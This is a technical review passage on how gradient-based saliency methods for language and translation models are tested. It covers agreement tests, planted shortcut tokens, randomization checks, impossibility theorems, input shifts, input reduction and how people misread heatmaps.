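Grammar sometimes determines which earlier word the next word should depend on. After "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", the verb should be "are" to agree with "companies", not "is" to agree with "U.S." or "Europe". In *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, Ding and Koehn (2021) used such cases to test whether saliency scores are highest for the right words. If the model predicts a plural verb, at least one plural noun must score higher than every singular noun. If it wrongly predicts a singular verb, at least one singular noun must score higher than every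 plural noun.

They used the same rule for coreference, where a pronoun has to match the gender of the person it refers to. One prefix is "The bride examined the son for injuries because". If the model continues with "she", "bride" should score higher than "son".

The choice of verb depends on meaning as well as agreement. After "At the polling station people", the words "polling station" make "vote" more likely than "sing", but they don't affect whether the verb should be plural. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced the model's last layer with a small trained layer that predicts only grammatical number or gender. This removes influences unrelated to agreement, but the scores then apply to a modified model.

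The models were an LSTM, a QRNN (a faster relative of the LSTM) and a 16-layer Transformer. SmoothGrad used 30 samples and integrated gradients 100 steps. The table gives the share of cases that passed when Ding and Koehn scored each word by gradient × input. A random choice would pass about half the time.

| Model and method | Agreement, news text | Agreement, constructed | Coreference, documents | Coreference, constructed |
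|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LSTM** | | | | |
| Plain gradient | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| **QRNN** | | | | |
| Plain gradient | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| **Transformer** | | | | |
| Plain gradient | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
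| SmoothGrad | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad was best on the Transformer in all four tests, while integrated gradients did better on the QRNN in three of them. With vector norms instead of gradient × input, the Transformer passed only 44 to 67 per cent of the cases, and smoothing barely helped. Norms are at a disadvantage in these tests because they cannot show that "Europe" counts against "are".

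Ding and Koehn call this a test of plausibility because it assumes that the model follows the grammar as a linguist would. In one of their examples, "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", the subject is "fact". A smaller version of the Transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but all three methods gave their highest score to a singular noun other than the subject. The case still passes because any singular noun counts as correct. The methods may have failed, or the model may have relied on the wrong noun.

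#### Small changes that should not matter

Ding and Koehn tested faithfulness by checking whether saliency scores stayed consistent when they replaced words in ways that should leave the model's reasoning unchanged, such as "nun" with "woman" and "son" with "boy". On the constructed coreference sentences, smoothing raised the correlation between the scores before and after replacement from 0.55 to 0.78 for the Transformer. For the QRNN, smoothing lowered the correlation from 0.57 to 0.18, even though it made the scores look more sensible.

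They also trained a smaller model to imitate each original and compared the two models' scores for the same text. For the Transformer, the correlation was between 0.58 and 0.69 with SmoothGrad and between 0.10 and 0.29 with plain gradients. For the LSTM, SmoothGrad lowered the correlation on three of the four datasets. The comparison assumes that a model that imitates another's output also works similarly. That is doubtful here because the small Transformer has 4 layers instead of 16 and predicts text less accurately, so a low correlation may reflect a real difference between the models.

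A saliency method can be consistent without being faithful. For example, a method that always gave the first word the highest score would be perfectly consistent, even though its scores didn't depend on the model.

The smaller models also show that a result for one model is a poor predictor of the result for another. On the constructed agreement sentences, integrated gradients passed 80 per cent of the cases with the four-layer QRNN and 98 per cent with its three-layer imitation. Ding and Koehn therefore recommend testing saliency methods on the exact model under study.

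#### Planted shortcuts

Instead of guessing which words a model uses, *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) trained classifiers to use particular ones. The procedure is:

1. Take a dataset of labelled texts and add invented tokens, such as #0 and #1, to the vocabulary.
2. Copy some of the texts, insert the new tokens at random positions and set the label by a rule. These copies make the dataset 20 per cent larger.
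3. Train one model on the extended data and another on the original data.
4. Test both on new texts in which only the rule determines the label.
5. Check whether each saliency method ranks the planted tokens first.

Under the simplest rule, #0 or #1 alone determines the label. Under another, it does so only if a third token is also present. Under the last, the order of #0 and #1 determines the label. The models trained on the extended data were right at least 99.7 per cent of the time on the new texts, while the others were right half the time. The trained models must have used the planted tokens, because nothing else in these texts predicts the label.

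The table gives precision, the share of top-ranked tokens that were planted, averaged over two film-review datasets and one toxic-comment dataset. Integrated gradients used the mask baseline for BERT and a zero baseline for the LSTM.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BERT** | | | |
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LIME (word masking) | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
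| Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| **LSTM** | | | |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME (word masking) | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gradient × input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Gradient norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

The gradient norm was nearly perfect on BERT and the worst of the four methods on the LSTM. On the single-token rule, gradient × input always found the planted token in the LSTM but missed it more than half the time in BERT. A method that finds single tokens may still miss pairs. For example, the precision of gradient × input on the LSTM fell from 1.0 for IMDB's single tokens to 0.35 for tokens in context.

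Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference to integrated gradients' poor results, except in some cases on BERT with the mask baseline. With a zero baseline, its precision on BERT matched that of gradient × input to two decimal places in all nine tests. Averaging the gradient's entries with their signs, as some earlier studies did, was no better than gradient × input on BERT, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel.

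Planted tokens give an unusually clear answer, but they are also unusually easy to find, because they occur only where the researchers put them and one or two of them determine the whole prediction. A translation model may combine weak evidence from many ordinary words, and high precision on planted tokens does not show that a method can divide credit among those words. Bastings and colleagues also trained each model only once.

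### Randomizing the model

Some saliency maps look convincing because they follow the input and hardly depend on the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed to detect this by replacing a trained model's weights with random ones. Since the weights hold everything the model has learned, the map should change. For the linear function

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

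the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights automatically give a new explanation. In a deep network, the researchers randomized all the weights, one layer after another, or a single layer on its own.

A related test trains a second model on data with shuffled labels, so it learns something other than the real task. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) explains that the maps from the two models should then differ clearly. Guided Backpropagation discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The review gives this method and one derived from it as examples that turned out not to depend on the model's parameters or training data.

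Yona and Greenfeld replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the outcome depends on the images. If an image contains only one object, a trained model and a random one may both produce a map of that object, because there is little else to highlight. They used images with several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random model. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed, so the test was no longer a reason to prefer either.

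Passing this test is also weak evidence that saliency scores are faithful. A method that generated arbitrary scores from the model's weights would pass, because its scores would change whenever the weights did, but they would explain nothing.

These experiments used images, but text models have a similar problem. In an untrained Transformer, the residual connection gives the latest token a direct route to the prediction. "Begin" could therefore get the highest prefix score for "by" before the model has learned any English. If so, randomizing the weights would leave that part of the heatmap unchanged, even if the saliency method works properly elsewhere. A fairer test, following Yona and Greenfeld, would use texts in which the word that determines the prediction is further back, as "ladies" is for "gentlemen".

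### Where the tests disagree

No method comes first in every test, and some results are close to opposites:

| Test | Model | Did well | Did poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and coreference | Transformer | smoothed gradient × input | gradient norm |
| Planted shortcuts | BERT | gradient norm | gradient × input |
| Planted shortcuts | LSTM | integrated gradients | gradient norm |
| Controlled sufficiency | Llama-3.1-8B | gradient methods, nearly tied | random scores |
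| Random token sets with deletion, SST-2 | seven language models | attention | gradient |

The results disagree partly because the tests measure different things. Agreement tests require a method to separate words that support a verb from words that oppose it, so the sign of the score matters. In a planted-shortcut test, the model depends heavily on one or two tokens, and the size of the gradient is enough to find them.

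The type of model also matters, but no one has explained why. Bastings and colleagues suggest that residual connections make BERT's gradients less noisy than the LSTM's. But Ding and colleagues had to smooth the gradients of a translation Transformer, which also has residual connections, to get good alignments.

Even smoothing does not always help. It improved signed gradients on Transformers in the alignment and agreement tests, but not in Achtibat and colleagues' question-answering test with Flan-T5. Plain gradient × input did badly on BERT's shortcuts and in translation, but beat the norm in three of the four agreement and coreference tests on the Transformer. A method's success in one test is therefore little reason to trust it on a different model or task.

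### Tests of target-prefix scores

Few of these tests cover the target prefix of a translation model. Ding and Koehn come closest, because they test language models, whose entire input is a prefix. They show that saliency scores can identify the noun that determines the form of a later verb. But their models have no source sentence, so the tests cannot show whether a method would correctly attribute "gentlemen" to "ladies and" in the prefix rather than to "Kollegen" in the source.

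The deletion tests on language models mostly don't alter generated text. Huang and Chan perturb the prompt, and Basu and Chakraborty's token-level tests use classification. Walker and Ewetz score the influence of earlier generated sentences but remove only prompt sentences. This tests the scores for generated sentences only indirectly, through their effect on the final ranking of prompt sentences. Walker and Ewetz describe their graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct account of the model's internal computation.

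In translation, the test by Li, Liu and colleagues includes prefix words but always pairs them with source words. Deletion tests could examine the prefix alone, but deleting "ladies" would leave "Commissioner , and", which the decoder would rarely have seen in training. Replacing it with another noun keeps the grammar but introduces a new meaning, so deletion and replacement could give different results, as they did for Basu and Chakraborty. Short prefixes also leave few random tokens for comparison. Before "gentlemen", the prefix has only four tokens besides the start marker. Even if removing "ladies" has the largest effect, a random choice would have picked it one time in four, so only an average over many sentences could show that the method does better than chance.

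## Known limits of gradient attributions

More samples or integration steps can make a gradient attribution more accurate, but they cannot change what the score measures, how the model encodes its input, or what the model has learned. Readers can also misinterpret a heatmap even when its scores are correct.

### Impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for a large class of attribution methods, no rule based only on the scores can guarantee better answers than guessing about how the output would respond if one feature changed. Such questions include whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output depends on the feature at all.

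The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the output (or average output) at the baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP (which is based on Shapley values) have both properties. Plain gradients, gradient × input and SmoothGrad are not complete, so the theorem does not apply to them.

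A model with a single input $x$ shows the idea of the proof. Let the input be 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness alone then fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever happens in between or nearby. The table gives three invented models, each made of straight lines between the listed points:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.8 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.2 | Score | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
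| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |

A and B have the same score, but increasing $x$ above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's. A and C behave identically between 0.8 and 1.2, yet A's score is 1 and C's is 0. So a score of zero doesn't mean the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded features had no effect because their Shapley values were close to zero.

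The argument extends to many features by linearity, because a model that ignores all but one feature reduces to the one-dimensional case. Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any two behaviours near the input, provided that the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood and the model class includes simple piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks of moderate size can represent.

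"Random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose a user has to decide from the score whether the output is rising or falling at the input. Specificity is the success rate that the user's rule guarantees for every rising model, and sensitivity is the rate it guarantees for every falling one. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Guessing "falling" with probability $\tau$, without looking at the model, gives a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1 - \tau$, which already reaches this limit. Both rates describe the worst case over all models in the class. The theorem therefore shows that the scores alone cannot rule out either behaviour, and any confidence in them has to come from further knowledge about the model. It doesn't imply that integrated gradients are wrong half the time on trained translation models.

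Errors can also be common on average. For the simple models $f(x) = ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and an input of 1, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the score has the wrong sign in 25 to 50 per cent of cases for a range of baselines. They also trained small networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether the scores predicted the effect of changing one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to chance in almost all experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than chance on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. None of the datasets contained text, and a single pixel usually matters far less than a word.

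#### What remains possible

All these methods are correct for linear models. For a small enough change, the gradient also reliably shows whether the output responds to a feature, while methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity can fail even at this. In the one-dimensional example, completeness still makes the score exactly equal to the effect of moving from the baseline to the input. With several tokens, it guarantees only that the scores sum to the effect of changing all the tokens together.

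Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on many changed inputs. They estimate that about 20,000 runs would have a more than 90 per cent chance of detecting whether a model responds to a 5 per cent change in any of ten features, provided that the output cannot change too steeply. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Questions about one word can take far fewer runs. An analyst who wants to know what "ladies" contributes to "gentlemen" can replace it with each of 20 other nouns and measure the effects in 20 forward passes.

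#### What the axioms leave open

The axioms used to justify integrated gradients also determine less than Sundararajan and colleagues claimed. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, report that Lerma and Lucas (2021) found other single paths that satisfy all of the axioms, including equal treatment of interchangeable features. The straight-line path that integrated gradients uses is therefore the simplest choice but not the only one.

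Lundstrom and colleagues also correct the claim that only averages over paths can satisfy the main axioms. The claim relies on a theorem from economics about dividing a shared cost that never falls as demand rises. A neural network's output can fall as an input rises, so the theorem does not apply directly, and paths that double back also satisfy the axioms. The result holds if another axiom is added.

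*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models can rely on different features. For instance, a translation system might learn to predict "gentlemen" mainly from "Kollegen" in one training run and mainly from "ladies and" in another. Faithful scores would then differ between the two runs even if the translations were identical.

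### Shifting the input

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, compared networks that make the same predictions from differently encoded inputs. The first network computes $w \cdot x + b$ in its first layer. The second receives every input with a constant vector $m$ added, and its bias compensates for the shift:

$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

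All later layers are identical, so the predictions and gradients are too. But gradient × input now multiplies the gradient $g$ by $x + m$, which changes the score by $g \cdot m$. Token A in the earlier example had the gradient (0.4, −0.2) and the embedding (1, 3), for a score of −0.2. If we add (1, 0) to its embedding and adjust the bias, the score becomes 0.4 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the token now seems to support the prediction instead of counting against it.

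Kindermans and colleagues tested whether shifting the inputs changes attribution scores, using two networks trained on handwritten digits. Pixel values ran from 0 to 1 in one network and from −1 to 0 in the other. Both networks were 98.3 per cent accurate and their gradients were identical, but their scores differed for gradient × input, for integrated gradients with a zero baseline and for a form of layer-wise relevance propagation. SmoothGrad didn't help, because it behaves like whichever method it averages. With a deliberately chosen shift, the heatmap for a digit showed a drawing of a cat.

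A Transformer allows a similar change because it adds a position vector to each token embedding. If we add $m$ to every row of the embedding table and subtract it from every position vector, the sums stay the same. If the output layer uses the same table, all logits shift by the same amount, which doesn't change the softmax output. The original and modified models give every translation the same probability, but their gradient × input scores differ by $g \cdot m$ at each token.

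#### Should the baseline shift too?

One reply is that a fair comparison must shift the baseline along with the input. Suppose heating costs fall by €2 for each degree Celsius. If we explain the cost at 20 °C relative to 0 °C, the score is −€40. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 32, and the score is still −€40. If we kept the number 0 as the baseline, the score would be about −€76, because we would be comparing 68 °F with 0 °F, which is much colder than 0 °C.

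*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that, for a family of methods that includes the one behind integrated gradients, the scores stay the same if the input, the baseline and the function are all converted to a new scale. The experiments by Kindermans and colleagues are consistent with this. When they used a black image as the baseline and took its value from the shifted data, integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks. The scores differed when the shift was a checkerboard pattern, because the uniformly black baseline did not contain the pattern. Adding the checkerboard to the baseline would have made the scores identical.

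This is a reason to prefer a mask or padding token as the baseline for text. Its embedding is a row of the same table, so it moves with all the others, and integrated gradients stay the same. A vector of zeros doesn't move, and gradient × input always uses zeros as its reference point. The reply does not settle which baseline is right, because an all-zero embedding, unlike zero degrees Celsius, has no known meaning.

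Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* that a language-processing model's gradients can be changed while its predictions stay nearly the same.

### Removing the least important words

Most deletion tests remove the words with the highest scores. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, removed the lowest-scoring ones instead, which should leave a short text containing the essential evidence. Their procedure, input reduction, works as follows:

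1. Record the model's prediction for the full text.
2. Score every word by gradient × input.
3. Remove the word with the lowest score.
4. If the prediction is still the same, return to step 2 with the shorter text. Otherwise, restore the last word and stop.

One of their examples asks where the Broncos, an American football team, practised before the Super Bowl. The accompanying passage gives one location for the Broncos and another for their opponents. The model marks the start and end of its answer in the passage, so it has two confidence values:

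| Question | Word removed next | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | Broncos | 0.90, 0.89 |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | the | 0.92, 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | for | 0.91, 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | Bowl | 0.92, 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | the | 0.94, 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | Where | 0.93, 0.90 |
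| did practice Super? | – | 0.40, 0.50 |

"Broncos" had the lowest score, even though it was the only word that identified the team in the question. The model gave the right answer, Stanford University, at every step. In another example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to the single word "did", while the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Feng and colleagues used three tasks: answering questions about a passage (SQuAD), answering questions about an image (VQA), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). To find the shortest possible texts, they also tried removing any of the five lowest-scoring words at each step. This left an average of 2.3 words for SQuAD and VQA and 1.5 for SNLI. Crowdworkers did much worse than the models on the reduced texts and showed little preference between them and randomly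 shortened ones.

#### Model or method?

The results do not show that the gradients misrepresented the model. Feng and colleagues found that gradient × input chose the same words for removal as deleting each word and measuring the effect. If the model's answer did not depend on "Broncos", a low score for that word was faithful, and the problem was in the model. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence in models that were never trained to be uncertain about incomplete questions. Better convergence is unlikely to fix this, since models from earlier stages of training gave similar results.

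The scores also changed sharply as Feng and colleagues removed words. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single deletion, while the answer stayed the same. They call this second-order sensitivity. A heatmap describes the effect of small changes to one particular text, and removing a word can greatly alter those effects. Several words with low scores may therefore matter a great deal together.

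#### Teaching the model to be uncertain

As a remedy, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the models on both normal and reduced texts. On normal texts $x$ with the correct answer $y$, training raised the probability of that answer. On reduced texts $\tilde{x}$, it raised the entropy $H$ of the prediction, so that the model spread its probability over many answers:

$$\sum_{(x,\,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

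where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second goal. Accuracy on normal texts barely changed. The average reduced question in SQuAD grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and the one about Tesla now stopped at "spend Astor money on?", with a confidence of 0.52. The table shows how often people answered correctly, in per cent (F1 for SQuAD):

| Task | Full text | Reduced text | Reduced text after fine-tuning |
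|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

The reduced texts became easier for people in every category except "neither", but in most categories they were still much harder than the full texts. Fine-tuning on randomly shortened texts did not produce this improvement, so the choice of words mattered. All three models used LSTMs or similar recurrent components, and the tasks involved choosing an answer, not generating a sentence. The results don't show how far a translation prefix could shrink before the model changed its next word.

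### Early words in recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, information from an early word has to pass through every later step before it reaches the output. If $h_t$ is the network's state at step $t$ and $T$ is the last step, the gradient of an output $S$ with respect to an earlier input $x_t$ is

$$\nabla_{x_t} S = u \; J_T \, J_{T-1} \cdots J_{t+1} \; V$$

where $u$ is the derivative of the output with respect to the last state, $V$ is the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to $x_t$, and each $J_i$ is the derivative of one state with respect to the state before it.

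Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) analyzed this product for LSTMs in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*. Over long distances, each factor $J_i$ depends mainly on the forget gate, a value between 0 and 1 that controls how much of its memory the network keeps. If every factor is 0.9, about 4 per cent of the gradient is left after 30 steps and 0.003 per cent after 100, an effect the paper calls vanishing saliency.

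The test used artificial sequences of 100 steps in which one block of steps distinguished the two classes and the rest was noise. The table shows the overlap between the saliency map and the input values (higher is better) and the model's accuracy in per cent. The overlap measure also counts noise in the input, so even good maps score far below 1.

| Model | Early block: overlap | Early block: accuracy | Middle block: overlap | Middle block: accuracy | Late block: overlap | Late block: accuracy |
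|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.000 | 53.4 | 0.000 | 98.6 | 0.019 | 100 |
| LSTM with self-attention | 0.048 | 100 | 0.048 | 100 | 0.045 | 100 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 | 100 | 0.124 | 100 | 0.110 | 100 |

The early-block result for the ordinary LSTM is weak evidence against saliency. The model was barely better than chance, so it had not learned to use the early block, and a low score there may be correct. The middle-block result is stronger evidence, because the LSTM's saliency map did not highlight that block even though the model could only have reached its 98.6 per cent accuracy by using it.

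Ismail and colleagues found the same bias in brain scans of people who performed a task and then rested. More than 70 per cent of the features that the LSTM's saliency map ranked in the top tenth came from the rest period, which contained no useful information about the task. Removing these features lowered the LSTM's accuracy by only 2 per cent, while removing the top features found by a model with input-cell attention lowered it by 6 per cent. Input-cell attention lets every step read all earlier inputs directly, which gives the gradient a shorter path back to them.

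#### What carries over to Transformers

Attention in a Transformer also connects distant tokens within one layer, so the gradient avoids the long product over time steps. The results for the LSTM with self-attention suggest that such direct connections remove most of the bias towards late inputs. This bias is more relevant to older recurrent translation models, and it may partly explain why Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) saw the influence of the input fade as their recurrent network's output grew longer.

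Position can still affect gradients in a Transformer, but theory predicts the opposite bias, towards early tokens. In a decoder, information can only move to the same or later positions, so early tokens have more routes to the last position. With five tokens and two layers, the first token has five routes to the last position, while the last token has only one. With three layers, the first token has 15. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) shows that a token's influence depends on the weighted sum over these routes and that, under certain assumptions, only the first token matters as the number of layers grows without limit. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) likewise finds that the bias towards early positions grows with depth.

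Real models may not follow this pattern closely. *Stochastic Parroting in Temporal Attention* (2026) points out that the limit result treats attention weights as independent of the input, which leaves out part of the gradient. Training can also teach a model to favour recent tokens. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that heavy attention to the first token limits how far a small change in one token spreads to others. In a translation model, the argument about routes applies to the target prefix but not to the source, because the encoder has no causal mask.

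Bias in the model differs from bias in the scores. If the first prefix token really has more influence, a high score for it is faithful. But in the LSTM's middle-block test, the scores missed evidence that the model was using.

### Small changes and removed words

When people ask whether a word mattered, they usually want to know what would happen if it were removed or replaced. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, which Guide Labs published in August 2026, argues that gradients instead measure the effect of an infinitely small change. A gradient accurately estimates the effect of replacing a word only if the model is roughly linear all the way from the word to its replacement. Ordinary training does not encourage this linearity, and a user who receives a finished model may have no way to check for it.

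The paper sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The first, agreement, requires the scores to predict the measured effect of a change within a stated tolerance, which gradients can fail to do. For example, if gradient × input predicts that removing a word will lower a logit by 1.5, but the logit falls by only 0.4, the error is 1.1. The second, validity, requires the model's training data to have included such changes, which it may not have if the change is deleting words or replacing them with zeros.

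#### Training for valid attributions

Guide Labs proposes changing the training. Its diffusion model, Steerling-8B, trains on randomly masked text, so it has learned to treat a mask as missing information. An input token's score is the drop in the output token's logit when a mask replaces that input token. This method uses erasure rather than gradients. The scores meet the agreement condition for masking one token because they measure exactly that effect. They may not match the effect of replacing "ladies" with "friends", or of masking several tokens together, so they can still miss redundant evidence.

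Steerling-8B also passes its predictions through a layer of labelled concepts, so users can see which topics contributed to an output. In a comparison by its developer, Guide Labs, it scored within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark result of similarly sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. Those models also differ in design and data, so the comparison can't show how much interpretability lowers performance. The approach is of limited use for explaining an existing translation model, because fine-tuning it with masks produces a new model whose attributions may not describe the old one.

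### How readers misread heatmaps

Even accurate scores can mislead if readers do not see them as intended. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers coloured heatmaps of 150 short reviews and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each review had been to the model. The researchers assigned the colours at random, which let them separate the effect of the colour from the effect of the word itself across 7,500 ratings.

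The ratings depended on more than colour. Participants tended to rate short words as less important, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They gave higher ratings to words in short sentences and to words with strong positive or negative meanings. Capital letters, a word's grammatical role and the number of heatmaps a participant had already seen also affected the ratings. Word length still mattered when Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with German fact-checking texts and with real integrated gradients.

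*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effects of word length, capital letters, grammatical role and display order on Wikipedia texts, using both random and SHAP scores. It also found that the colours of neighbouring words influence how people read a word's score.

Translation heatmaps contain many such features. German nouns are often long and always begin with a capital letter, so "Kolleginnen" may look more important than "by" when both have the same score. The participants were not specialists, so researchers who read heatmaps every day may be less easily misled.

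Schuff and colleagues found that bar charts removed the effect of word length, because a bar's size doesn't depend on the number of letters. Adjusting the colours to compensate for predicted misreadings reduced the drift in ratings during the study. Printing the saliency scores next to the words would be another simple safeguard, though they did not report testing it.
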